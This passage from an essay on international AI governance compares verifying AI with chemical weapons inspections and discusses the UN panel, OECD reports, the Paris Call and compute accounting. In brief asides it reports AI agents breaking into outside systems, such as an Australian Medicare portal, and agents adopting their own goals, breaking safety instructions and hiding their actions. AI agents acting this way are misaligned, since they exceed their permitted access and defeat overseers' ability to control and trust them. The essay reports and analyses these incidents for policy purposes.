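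The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas from AI science to human rights. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. If that rate holds, a figure in one annual report will be too low by a factor of three to eight by the time the next appears.

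Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, although its report names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of some harms. He fears that governments will copy the omission into policy. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because a definition of AI does not have to settle who is responsible for it. But a government that wants information needs to know who must provide it, and a definition that omits developers is a poor basis for working that out.

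The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief on a single subject, in September, was about the Hugging Face breach. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it. The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

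The panel had no right to see how OpenAI had trained the agents involved, and METR had not seen this either. An OPCW inspector in the same position would have asked for the training records. The panel relied instead on wider research, which is a reasonable way to identify a general danger but cannot establish what caused this breach.

### Voluntary reports and declarations

In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process code. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems, govern themselves and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

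Asking companies the same questions makes them easier to compare, and publishing the answers lets critics and employees who know the facts challenge them. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a company can decline to take part or describe its procedures in general terms without mentioning any failures. The questions are mainly about how a company handles risk, so an accurate answer could reveal nothing about a particular model.

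In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could be useful, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own logs. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Google's and Meta's models had also got into other organisations' systems that year.

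Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very short for negotiating a treaty with inspections. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which then took over four years to come into force. Countries might be able to agree within a year on a framework limited to common incident reports.

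### Why governments hold back too

An international body usually gets information about companies through governments, which have secrets of their own. A government that learns its developers have built a very good hacking model may want to use it, or at least keep rivals from learning how good it is. Even for chemicals, American law lets the president refuse an OPCW inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

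International inspections would be a less even exchange for AI than for chemicals, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Chemical plants are spread around the world, so a government that opens its own plants to inspectors gets assurance about its neighbours' plants in return. With AI, two countries would supply nearly all the secrets and roughly 190 others would receive them. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN panel in February 2026, although the panel cannot demand anything.

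Countries without frontier AI developers still bear some of the risk, as Australia found when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal. They can require companies to provide information in return for access to their markets, as the EU does, but few have a market as large as the EU's.

The concentration of AI development could also make an agreement easier, because only two governments and a handful of companies would have to accept inspectors. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, signed in a period of much deeper hostility, is a precedent. Soviet inspectors lived near a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah and monitored what left its gates, while Americans did the same at a Soviet factory. Both sides thought they gained from the arrangement. For a similar agreement on AI, Washington and Beijing would each have to believe that seeing the other's work was worth showing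 some of its own.

### Counting computers instead of chemicals

Chemical inspectors have the advantage of knowing what they are looking for. Sarin has a fixed formula, and any competent laboratory can identify it. A model's ability to hack a company depends on its tools, its instructions and how long it runs, so two careful testers can reach different answers. A mass balance works because chemicals cannot be duplicated, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights in minutes. The members of the Convention have also agreed on what to ban, while no such agreement exists for AI.

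The chemical lists are incomplete, though. The OPCW's members added the Novichok nerve agents only in November 2019, 20 months after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. At the UN panel's estimated pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would double three to five times in that period. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin not on the lists. The treaty still applied, because it bans the use of any toxic chemical to kill or harm people. The lists mainly determine what countries declare and where inspectors routinely go. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad duty with a narrow, countable trigger for inspections.

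Proponents of such an agreement usually want to count computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is detectable and quantifiable, that suppliers can withhold it, and that very few companies make the most advanced chips. A training run at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 30,000 chips of a type common in 2024 for over three months, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed. An installation of that size draws tens of megawatts and is hard to hide.

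Inspectors can also account for computing time much as they do for thiodiglycol, by comparing the total available with the uses a company reports. Over 100 days, 30,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days. If the company attributes 1.8 million to serving customers and 0.9 million to a declared training run, 300,000 chip-days are unaccounted for, about a tenth of what a run at the threshold would need.

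*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking such figures by having chips occasionally store a record of the weights they are working on. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors where those weights came from, and governments would track who buys the chips. Inspectors would only have to examine a sample of the chips. If a tenth of a site's chips had worked on a hidden run, checking 44 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

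Critics reply that any computing threshold goes out of date. Supporters would lower it regularly, which is feasible but would subject more companies to the rules each time. A developer could also split a training run between several small sites, and governments would probably exempt military data centres. Shavit's scheme depends on chips that keep trustworthy records, and the millions of chips already in use were not built to do this. Declarations of large data centres could start sooner, since electricity use and satellite images provide a rough way to check them.

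A declaration would still describe the size of a training run and not the behaviour of the model. If OpenAI had declared its prototype to an international body in the spring of 2026, the body would have known that the model existed, but not that its agents were misbehaving. The ink factory's declaration is similarly limited, since it gives the OPCW a quantity and an address, and inspectors learn the rest when they visit.
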